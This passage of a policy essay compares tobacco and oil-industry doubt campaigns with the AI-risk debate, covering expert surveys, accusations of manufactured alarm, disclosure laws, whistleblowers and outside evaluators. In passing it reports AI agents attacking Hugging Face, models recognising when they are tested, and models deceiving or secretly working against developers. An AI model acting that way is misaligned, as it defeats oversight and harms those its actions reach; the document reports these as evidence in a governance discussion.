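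A consensus message might still work for narrower findings, for example that some models can tell a test from real use. Researchers would first have to ask the relevant experts that exact question, as they did with climate scientists. Campaigners could then quote, say, 95% agreement about test recognition as if it were agreement about extinction.

Inoculation teaches people to recognize a misleading technique, so it doesn't require agreement on probabilities. People could learn to notice when someone uses an assessment's admitted uncertainty about bioweapons to cast doubt on all its other findings. But anyone can issue such a warning. In their experiment, van der Linden and colleagues used a short inoculation which warned that "some politically motivated groups use misleading tactics". The September 2026 posts that described AI safety as a "doomer cult" were a similar warning, directed against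 the people who study AI risk.

Warnings can also make people too suspicious. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of online games that teach players to spot fake news. The players had become more likely to call any item false, including true ones, and no better at telling true from false. A similar warning about AI could lead people to dismiss Arvind Narayanan's argument about unreliable probabilities as readily as a paid influencer's video.

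## Honest dissent, company warnings and the charge of manufactured alarm

Cigarette makers spent decades denying that their product killed people. In 2023, by contrast, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks the danger of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The evidence is also different. In the 1950s researchers could compare how many smokers and non-smokers got lung cancer. The gravest AI risks, such as human extinction, haven't happened, so estimates of them are forecasts, and an honest expert can reject a forecast without ignoring any data. This makes it harder to tell a doubt campaign from a real disagreement. It also makes people suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger on purpose, which hardly anyone suspected of tobacco companies.

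### Baum's conditions, eight years later

The risk researcher Seth Baum asked in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018) whether doubts about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, could serve political ends. He called such doubt politicized scepticism, which is close to manufactured doubt. He saw hints of it among AI academics, who had reason to play down grand predictions because the field had lost funding when earlier ones failed.

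But in 2018 the sceptics ran no advertising campaigns and spent no large sums. They also seldom attacked the scholars they disagreed with, and when the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published a quotation comparing the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump, he added an apology.

Baum also described the conditions that would make politicized scepticism more likely or more effective. Most of them now hold.

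| Condition | In 2018 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation threatens large profits | Nobody knew how profitable advanced AI would be | Anthropic alone has reached a valuation of $965 billion, and states have passed AI laws |
| Shareholders can push a company into it | Founders held most of the votes at Facebook and Alphabet | They still do, but some executives and investors now pay for political campaigns themselves |
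| People in the industry dislike regulation | Technology entrepreneurs leaned liberal but opposed it | Some of them finance opposition to state AI laws |
| Honest sceptics supply arguments | Many did | Many still do, mostly without industry pay |
| Companies employ the experts | Often | More often, but many of these experts warn of danger |
| Research cannot easily settle the question | True | Less true of hacking and deception, still true of extinction |
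| AI companies control what people read | Through search engines and social media | Through chatbots as well |

Baum's finding about money is out of date now that networks such as Leading the Future spend heavily on elections. But no one has yet run a large advertising campaign against findings about AI risk, as cigarette makers did against findings about smoking.

Baum also expected the companies' own experts to make persuasive sceptics. He compared this to having agronomists who grow tobacco study whether it causes cancer. So far, many of these experts have warned of the risks instead. Jacob Coxon, for example, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned with his warning. Baum's own paper contained early signs of this, citing a survey of 45 projects to build general AI that found only two dismissive of the risks.

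A company could use its chatbot to spread doubt quietly, by training it to tell users that the risk from AI is negligible. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) suggests that this has not happened on a large scale. The study surveyed 241 language models from 33 developers on how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something similar, and the typical answer was about 10%. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates. The models learned from what people have written, probably including news of earlier surveys, so their answers are weak evidence about the risk itself.

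### How far AI researchers agree

The question came from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues. About 10% responded, and it analysed 1,580 of the responses.

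Researchers in the survey estimated the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%, because a minority gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. Seventy-two percent wanted more research on AI safety.

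Respondents disagreed about how fast AI should develop. Asked which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. Opinion may have shifted after the events of 2026, but the two surveys cannot establish that because their samples and questions differed.

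A 10% response rate invites the objection that worried researchers were keener to answer. Suppose that people who put the risk at 10% or more were r times as likely to respond as everyone else, and that their true share of the field is s. Then:

share among respondents = (r × s) ÷ (r × s + 1 − s)

If 51% of respondents hold this view, but researchers who hold it were twice as likely to respond as those who don't, the true share is 34%. If they were three times as likely, it is 26%. A bias that strong would refute the claim that half of AI researchers hold this view, but a large minority still would.

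Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, gives reasons in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to think the bias is small. In the 2023 round, the invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median, 5%, as the whole group. Grace is defending her own work, and the 2023 round had a higher response rate, 15%, but critics can repeat these checks. AI Impacts also thinks the latest survey under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

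The wording of the question is a more serious problem. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, tried several wordings in 2023, and the share who put the risk at 10% or more ranged from 38% to 51%. Wording mattered much more when researchers forecast how soon machines could replace human workers. In the 2024 answers, they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but even odds that machines would be able to take over every occupation only by 2098. Since two nearly identical questions produced answers 56 years apart, it would be unwise to attach much importance to whether the median risk is 5% or 10%.

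Other groups give very different estimates. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts debated with superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Months of argument did little to narrow their disagreement.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
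| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 59 people attending a summit on existential risks, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

The estimates vary partly because the questions differed, since disempowerment includes more than extinction, and partly because different people answered them. People go to a summit on existential risks because they already think the risks are large. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning about the subject might have made the others more concerned, or people who were already concerned might have been more likely to learn about it.

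Experts consider lesser disasters more likely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed, though a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 40% of the national security practitioners surveyed saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people by 2050.

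Experts therefore have no consensus on the probability of extinction, and someone who puts it near zero is not denying a settled finding. A campaigner could still misrepresent how many experts are worried, for example by claiming that hardly any serious researchers fear an AI catastrophe, which surveys show is false. Saying that extinction is AI researchers' greatest worry would be equally misleading. In a survey of more than 4,000 of them, only 3% named it as their main concern. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about false information, while 46% were that concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals.

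A tobacco-style doubt campaign would have to attack the shared assessments' narrower findings, such as that some models can tell when they are being tested, because those findings are based on observations rather than forecasts.

### The charge against the companies

Critics suspect AI companies of using fear to advertise their products, to distract governments from harm that AI already does, or to obtain rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, compares the companies with the tobacco industry. He argues that cigarette makers asked for more evidence of present harm, while AI executives direct attention to future harm. He adds that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents.

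Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In 2021 the European Commission was worried about proven problems such as discrimination, and its documents on the risks of AI did not mention the collapse of society. In March 2023, with the EU's AI Act under negotiation, Elon Musk and others called for a pause in training new models, but none of the executives who signed the call observed the pause. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril says that within months she was pushing to weaken the AI Act.

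Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter calling for a pause, which is a reason to doubt his motives. But the letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about extreme risks, and most signatories did not run an AI company. The final AI Act kept its rules on discrimination and added duties for developers of the most capable models, which several developers had lobbied against. If companies talked about extinction to escape the Act, the plan partly backfired. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines also count against the idea that such talk distracts the public from present harms. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives secretly agreed on a strategy. He thinks they saw that the story worked and kept telling it, which is plausible but hard to test.

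The computer scientist Cal Newport focuses more on the ethics of the companies' conduct than on strategy. In June 2026 Anthropic published a report on how AI systems could improve themselves beyond human control. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport compares this to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing while less careful carmakers exist. He calls such warnings "doom trolling". He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they must stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

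Many people inside the companies say they are in neither position. They think powerful AI is coming whatever they do and that they can make it safer by taking part. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and says he would leave if he did not think his work reduced the danger. Unlike Ford, which could protect its customers by recalling its own trucks, Anthropic could not protect anyone from a rival's AI by closing down.

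That belief is also very convenient for someone with a well-paid job at an AI company. Geoffrey Irving has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the odds of extinction at about one in two. He thinks the companies exaggerate how much they depend on each other and could stop on their own. Newport's argument therefore gives some reason to criticize what the companies do, but it does not show that they are lying about their fears.

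Newport wants the companies to behave like normal makers of consumer products, explaining the benefits and saying they do not intend to cause existential damage. But Brown & Williamson, a tobacco company, was also a normal maker of consumer products, so behaving like one does not ensure that a company discloses the dangers it knows about. If a company's researchers see a serious danger, an assessment body needs to hear about it, and reassuring advertisements would not help.

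### Scott Alexander's replies

In October 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called the stories about corporate plots "clearly false". He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

For the views of outside experts, Alexander cites the AI Impacts survey and the pioneers of deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio began campaigning the same year. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, is not worried and runs a $3 billion AI company. Alexander also lists people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

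This is Alexander's best reply, because it would hold even if every chief executive were a cynic. But "just as concerned" goes a little too far. The survey had few respondents from the leading companies, so it is a poor guide to how their staff compare with academics. The news also covers people who resign with a warning but not those who leave unworried. Abdalla and Abdalla found that many academics have taken company money, though nobody has shown that the money makes them more afraid of AI.

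His point about the leaders' history is well documented. Dario Amodei took part in a written debate about the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Their AI products did not exist yet, so they cannot have invented the fear to sell them.

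They could still have used it later. But Altman sounded more optimistic once he had a product to sell, telling an interviewer in 2023 that he did not think "we're all going to go extinct". Other technology bosses have mostly dismissed the danger. Mark Zuckerberg called such fears "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos called them "overhyped" in 2018. These statements make it less likely that talk of extinction is the industry's sales strategy.

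Coxon's account is also evidence against exaggeration. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press while expressing fear in private. Mobil's staff likewise expressed more worry in internal papers than the company did in its advertisements. But Coxon is one former employee, and no court has forced the AI companies to disclose their files.

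Frightening the public has certainly been risky for the AI industry, given how many Americans now want the government to keep AI under human control, but something that harms an industry can still benefit one company in it. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, and some customers may choose it for that reason. In May 2023 Altman suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models, which would probably have been harder on newcomers than on OpenAI. His suggestion is good evidence for the theory that companies want regulation to keep out competitors, but OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047 the following year is evidence against it.

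A sincere belief can still serve commercial interests. Joel Morganroth believed in his quick test for heart drugs before any company paid him, and the companies paid him because his belief suited them. Investors may choose founders in the same way. Someone who has thought for ten years that AI will be powerful enough to end the world also thinks that such power could make a fortune. Investors who want that fortune will tend to fund that person, even if everyone involved is honest.

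Alexander's evidence therefore makes it very unlikely that the companies deliberately invented the warnings, but it does not rule out that they benefit commercially from them. Such a benefit would not make a warning false. METR's findings about the agents that attacked Hugging Face would be just as informative if every AI company's shares had risen on the news.

### Who pays for the warnings

Groups that campaign about AI risk, like the researchers, depend on a few rich donors. Open Philanthropy has given millions of dollars to the Center for AI Safety, which organized the extinction statement. Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research through the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million at the time.

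Open Philanthropy also paid for fellowships that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies, as *Politico* reported in October 2023. Critics feared that the fellows would focus Congress's attention on remote dangers and promote licensing rules that would suit OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had ties to Open Philanthropy.

The Center for AI Safety openly campaigns about AI safety, and Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, so campaign groups like these are not front groups in the usual sense. A senator's assistant might still not know who pays an expert working in the same office, and the fellowship programme would have been wise to disclose this to everyone the expert advised.

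The donors' shares in Anthropic complicate the question of motive. Rules that only large developers could meet might make those shares more valuable, while a long halt to AI development would probably make them worth much less. Greed is therefore a poor explanation for a grant to a group that wants a halt, but a more plausible one for a grant to a group that wants licences. Conviction is enough to explain either grant, as it is for the giving of many free-market donors on the other side.

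### Tests for harmful dissent

If money is a poor guide to honesty, other features of an argument might be better ones. In 2015 the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner tried to define when dissent harms science. It can waste researchers' time on bad objections, or frighten them into avoiding a subject or softening their conclusions. Biddle and Leuschner distinguished producer risk, the risk of wrongly restricting a harmless product, from public risk, the risk of wrongly allowing a harmful one. They argued that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful if four conditions hold together:

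- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research violates the established standards of the field.
- It avoids producer risk at the expense of public risk.
- The two risks fall largely on different people.

Philip Morris's proposal to ignore any relative risk of 2 or less would meet all four. People would die if second-hand smoke was wrongly judged safe, epidemiologists had no such rule, and the proposal protected cigarette sales while putting non-smokers at risk.

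Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that no test of this kind reliably separates bad dissent from good. Motives are hard to know. People disagree about which consequences are severe and who should bear which risks. A good critic may violate a field's standards because the standards are wrong. Clair Patterson, for example, was right to reject Robert Kehoe's view of how much lead in the body is normal. Biddle and Leuschner's test would not have counted Patterson's dissent as bad, because he was trying to protect the public, but a cruder rule against unorthodox methods would have.

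De Melo-Martín and Intemann also worry that once institutions start to label dissent as harmful, critics who have a point may keep quiet to avoid the label. The two would rather have scientists earn the public's trust and have everyone argue openly about the values behind a policy. That is sound advice for most disputes, but it gives a government little help against a campaign like Philip Morris's while it is under way.

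### One sceptic and one warner

LeCun is a good subject for these tests because he is eminent, rejects the warnings and has a financial interest. Evan Hubinger is on the other side. He leads Anthropic's work in alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that in September 2026 he put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%.

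Biddle and Leuschner's test does not count against LeCun. If he is wrong, the result could be human extinction, but there are no established standards for estimating the probability of extinction, so he cannot have violated them. The condition that the people who profit differ from those who suffer is also hard to apply to extinction. Cigarette executives could avoid lung cancer by not smoking, whereas an AI that killed everyone would kill LeCun's investors too. The two groups are more clearly separate for smaller harms, such as AI-run hacking.

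Hubinger cannot fail the test, because it covers only people who put producers' interests before the public's safety. A reversed version would cover shoddy research that places heavy burdens on others to prevent an imaginary danger. Hubinger would pass that too, because he presented his estimate as a personal one.

Three plainer questions apply equally well to both men.

| Question | LeCun | Hubinger |
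|---|---|---|
| Who pays him? | His own AI company, and Meta before that | Anthropic |
| Does he disclose it? | Yes | Yes |
| Does his claim change with evidence? | He kept his general view after a specific prediction failed | He separates today's models from future ones, but nobody can check his forecast for years |

The question about pay would disqualify both, which is the kind of error de Melo-Martín and Intemann warn about. The people who know most about advanced AI usually work for companies that sell it. The same question would have cleared the Marshall Institute when it first questioned global warming, because the institute was avoiding corporate money at the time.

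How each man responds to evidence matters more. In January 2022 LeCun said that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. He kept arguing that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence. He may still be right, since one bad example does not refute a general argument, but the failed prediction should have made him less confident.

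According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Hubinger also said that the risk from current models is low and that researchers have no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Other experts can examine both statements now, and someone could disprove the second by producing a plan that works. His 10% figure is harder to test, because ten years without an extinction would be unsurprising even if he were right.

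Some people who warn about AI do revise their views. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. People whose estimates fell after a reassuring result are harder to find. LeCun could say in advance which AI ability would worry him, and Hubinger could say which test results would bring his estimate below 10%.

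## Defences through courts, disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules

In 1988 a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, hired Merrell Williams as a paralegal to sort internal papers for its client Brown & Williamson. He secretly copied thousands of pages. In May 1994 about 4,000 pages reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, from a sender using the name "Mr. Butts". They included a 1963 memo in which Addison Yeaman called nicotine addictive. Brown & Williamson went to court to get the papers back from the university's library and lost. The library put them online in July 1995.

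Lawsuits opened the files of the whole industry, while the leak exposed one company and happened only because one man was willing to break his duty of confidentiality.

### How courts opened the tobacco files

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, in a process called discovery. In August 1994, Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the cigarette makers for the cost of treating smokers, and used discovery more extensively than anyone had before against the industry. The companies eventually handed over about 35 million pages, which filled warehouses in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England.

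Individual memos were hard to find among the 35 million pages, so Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick also made the companies hand over their lawyers' indexes. The companies held back many other papers under attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential unless they further a crime or fraud. In 1998 Fitzpatrick applied that exception and ordered the release of about 39,000 documents. The companies settled that May, shortly before the jury was due to begin deliberating, and agreed to pay the state about $6 billion and keep the documents open to the public.

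In November 1998, 46 other states signed the Master Settlement Agreement. The companies promised them about $206 billion over 25 years, closed the Council for Tobacco Research, and agreed to post the released documents online. The university in San Francisco later gathered these into a permanent archive, which now holds more than 14 million documents. The university has since added papers from other industries, including many of the DuPont and 3M files on PFAS.

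The US Justice Department sued tobacco companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law written to fight organized crime. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking. The government had sought $280 billion of the companies' profits, but an appeals court had already held that the law lets judges prevent future violations but not take away past gains. Kessler instead ordered the companies to publish corrective statements on five subjects, including addiction and second-hand smoke.

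The companies then spent 11 years appealing, much of the time over wording. In 2015 they won the removal of a preamble saying that they had deliberately deceived the American public. The statements first ran in newspapers and on television in November 2017, nearly 64 years after *A Frank Statement*. In a national survey the next year, about four in ten adults said they had seen them.

Without the documents, nobody could have shown that the tobacco industry's research committee steered its grants away from inconvenient work, or that Philip Morris planned a campaign against the World Health Organization's cancer agency. The documents' effect on smoking is harder to isolate because cigarette makers raised their prices by 45 cents a pack as soon as they signed the Master Settlement Agreement, and higher prices reliably reduce smoking, whatever people think of the companies. Smoking had also been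 falling since the 1960s.

Forty years passed between *A Frank Statement* and the box from "Mr. Butts", and smoking killed more than 20 million Americans in the half-century after 1964. A court can punish a doubt campaign and leave historians an excellent record of it, but an assessment body needs the evidence while it is writing its report. Legal discovery can also make the record worse, because companies that fear it learn not to write things down, as the legal advice quoted by Casper and colleagues shows.

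### Climate lawsuits

Climate plaintiffs use much the same theory as the states that sued over tobacco. They argue that companies misled the public about a danger they understood, and so should pay part of the cost. More than 30 such suits by American states, cities and counties were pending or had been filed by October 2026, according to Woodruff (2026), in *Will Boulder's climate lawsuit proceed?*

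In the most important case, the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor in 2018. The companies deny wrongdoing. They tried and failed to move the case to federal court, and Colorado's supreme court let it go ahead in May 2025. They then appealed to the US Supreme Court, which agreed in February 2026 to hear the case, as Reuters' *US Supreme Court to hear Exxon and Suncor bid* (2026) reported.

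At the hearing on 5 October, the companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, argued that Colorado cannot apply its own law to emissions from the whole world. Earlier Supreme Court rulings partly support him. National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* (2026) explains that they limit the power of a state harmed by pollution to apply its law to the state where the pollution starts. Boulder replied that it is suing over deception and wants money, not lower emissions, but nobody at the hearing argued about what Exxon knew.

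Justice Elena Kagan asked whether federal law should have blocked the tobacco suits too. According to Grist's *Supreme Court wrestles with who should pay for climate change* (2026), she pointed out that the companies could go on selling cigarettes after those suits but had to cut back their marketing and pay for awareness campaigns. Shanmugam answered that smokers had suffered injury "quite directly". A smoker's cancer does come from the cigarettes he bought, whereas a flood in Colorado has some connection to fuel that billions of people burned. But this difference matters more for how much Exxon should pay than for whether it deceived anyone.

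Justice Samuel Alito, who owns shares in oil companies, withdrew from the case. CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* explains that if the other eight split evenly, the Colorado ruling stands and Boulder can continue its suit. The Court could also decide that it took the case too early. A broad ruling for the companies could cripple most of the other suits. Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026) reports that such a ruling could also threaten laws in Vermont and New York that charge oil companies for climate damage. KSUT's *SCOTUS hears arguments on whether Colorado or federal court should hear Boulder* (2026) reports that no decision is expected before spring 2027.

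Honolulu's lawsuit has gone further. In January 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear the oil companies' appeal, which allowed the city's lawyers to start seeking documents and questioning executives under oath, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Boulder lawsuit seeking to make oil companies pay for climate change* (2025). But trial judges threw out suits by Baltimore in 2024 and New Jersey in 2025.

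Minnesota settled its suit less than four years after filing it. Boulder is still arguing, eight years after filing, about whether its case can go to trial. The best-known Exxon papers came from journalists, an archive and the company itself, so nobody yet knows what full discovery would add to them.

### Keeping the interest out

A government can also try to keep a company away from the people who assess or regulate its product. The strictest example is Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which took effect in 2005 and has more than 180 parties. The article requires them to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Under guidelines from 2008, written by people who had read the released documents, officials should meet the industry only when necessary and in public view, refuse partnerships with it, and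 keep its employees off bodies that set health policy.

Most of the evidence on Article 5.3 concerns whether governments follow it. Gary Fooks and colleagues found in 2017 that governments had only partly implemented the guidelines. Campaigners who score countries on tobacco industry interference reported in 2023 that more countries had got worse than had improved. Japan is a party to the treaty, but its finance ministry still owns more than a third of Japan Tobacco. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. Such uneven application makes the rule difficult to evaluate, because the governments that apply it strictly were probably keener on tobacco control to begin with.

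IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, uses a milder rule. Its experts declare their interests before they join a working group. Someone with a relevant conflict and rare knowledge can attend as an "invited specialist" and answer questions, but cannot chair the group, draft its interpretation of the evidence or vote. Companies can send observers.

The 2015 glyphosate assessment tested this rule in an unexpected way. One invited specialist, Christopher Portier, worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group. Soon after the meeting, he became a paid consultant to lawyers suing over glyphosate. IARC had kept him from voting, so the rule worked as designed, but critics could still easily allege bias. An agency can do little about jobs its experts take after it has vetted them.

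Some journals refuse tobacco-funded research. *PLOS Medicine* adopted this policy in 2010 and the *BMJ* in 2013. In 2003 the *BMJ* had published a study, partly funded by the industry, that found no significant link between second-hand smoke and deaths. Its editor at the time, Richard Smith, argued that refusing to publish it would suppress data. He had a point, because much of the research on devices that heat tobacco without burning it now comes from the cigarette makers that sell them. If good journals won't print that research, it will appear in weaker ones, where fewer competent reviewers see it.

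Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire, though it seems like a compromise because the expert stays and the reader is warned. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had students estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view of the jar.

| Adviser's position | Average value the adviser suggested | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Paid when the estimate was accurate | $16.50 | $14 |
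| Paid when the estimate was high, and kept this secret | $20 | $17 |
| Paid when the estimate was high, and the estimator knew | $24 | $18 |

The advisers exaggerated most when the conflict was disclosed, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The students discounted the advice, but not enough. But when Sunita Sah and Loewenstein later let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, those who would have to disclose it tended to avoid it. So disclosure may do more good by discouraging people from taking the money than by warning readers.

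Conflict-of-interest rules can also be used against scientists. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, barred scientists who held the agency's research grants from its advisory committees, saying the money compromised them. He did not bar employees of the industries the agency regulates. Courts ruled against the policy in 2020, after it had been in force for more than two years.

Excluding industry entirely would harm an AI assessment more than it harmed tobacco assessments, because AI companies have much of the expertise and nearly all the data on the newest models. IARC's rule would suit AI better. Under it, the four members of the UN panel whose main jobs are at large technology firms could explain how models are trained and tested, while the other 36 would write the assessment and decide its conclusions.

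### Laws that make AI companies produce evidence

Neither approach gives an assessment body information that the company prefers to withhold. Disclosure laws try to provide it, and unlike lawsuits, they apply before anyone can prove harm.

| Law | What developers of the most powerful models must disclose | To whom | From when | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety plans, and a report on each new model | The public | January 2026 | Trade secrets and security details, if the company describes and justifies the cuts |
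| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days; summaries of risks from models used internally | The state's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 | The reports themselves, which are exempt from public records requests |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety plans; incidents within 72 hours | The public; state officials | January 2027 | Trade secrets and security details |
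| European Union, AI Act | Technical documents, risk assessments, serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Nearly everything except a summary of the training data |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, order a company to give it access to a model, appoint independent experts to test the model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is negligible for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

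California's definition of a critical incident is also narrow. It mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, along with models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that breaks into another company without hurting anyone might not qualify. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous summaries once a year, so an assessment body may learn that an incident occurred but not what happened.

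All these laws rely on the company to describe itself accurately. An early draft of SB 53 required outside audits, but California's legislators removed that requirement. Illinois's SB 315 uses audits, in which someone other than the developer checks the developer's claims. Whether that improves the evidence will depend on how the auditor is chosen and what it is allowed to see, which are also the two open questions for the voluntary schemes.

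In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested this accusation, but if the case reaches discovery, the state could demand OpenAI's internal records of all 80 incidents.

### Whistleblowers

Merrell Williams did more for the public's knowledge of tobacco than any disclosure law of his time, and Brown & Williamson took him to court for it. SB 53 would not have helped him, because it protects only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, when they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other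 staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct, although many of the worrying things a company can do with AI are legal.

European whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They extend to contractors but leave lawyers' confidentiality intact, so even in Europe they would not protect a paralegal who leaked a client's files.

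SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people to whom an employee may safely disclose information. This gap began to matter in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and a company is entitled to punish real leaks. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. If so, evaluators will learn less from employees, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

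### Embedded evaluators

OpenAI says outside teams have tested its models before release since GPT-4. These teams usually receive a model and run their tests on it. An embedded evaluator instead works inside the company for weeks or months, with access closer to an employee's, and can look for problems the company has not thought to mention.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that such evaluators publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Yet as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not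 asking to approve whole reports.

What the companies have agreed to since varies a great deal:

| Evaluator | Work | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk staff | No approval needed; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Reviews the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
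| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months, on whether models could secretly work against their developer | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential material, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Studies the inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

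Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* is the source for the Anthropic terms. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* is the source for most of the terms OpenAI announced on 16 November.
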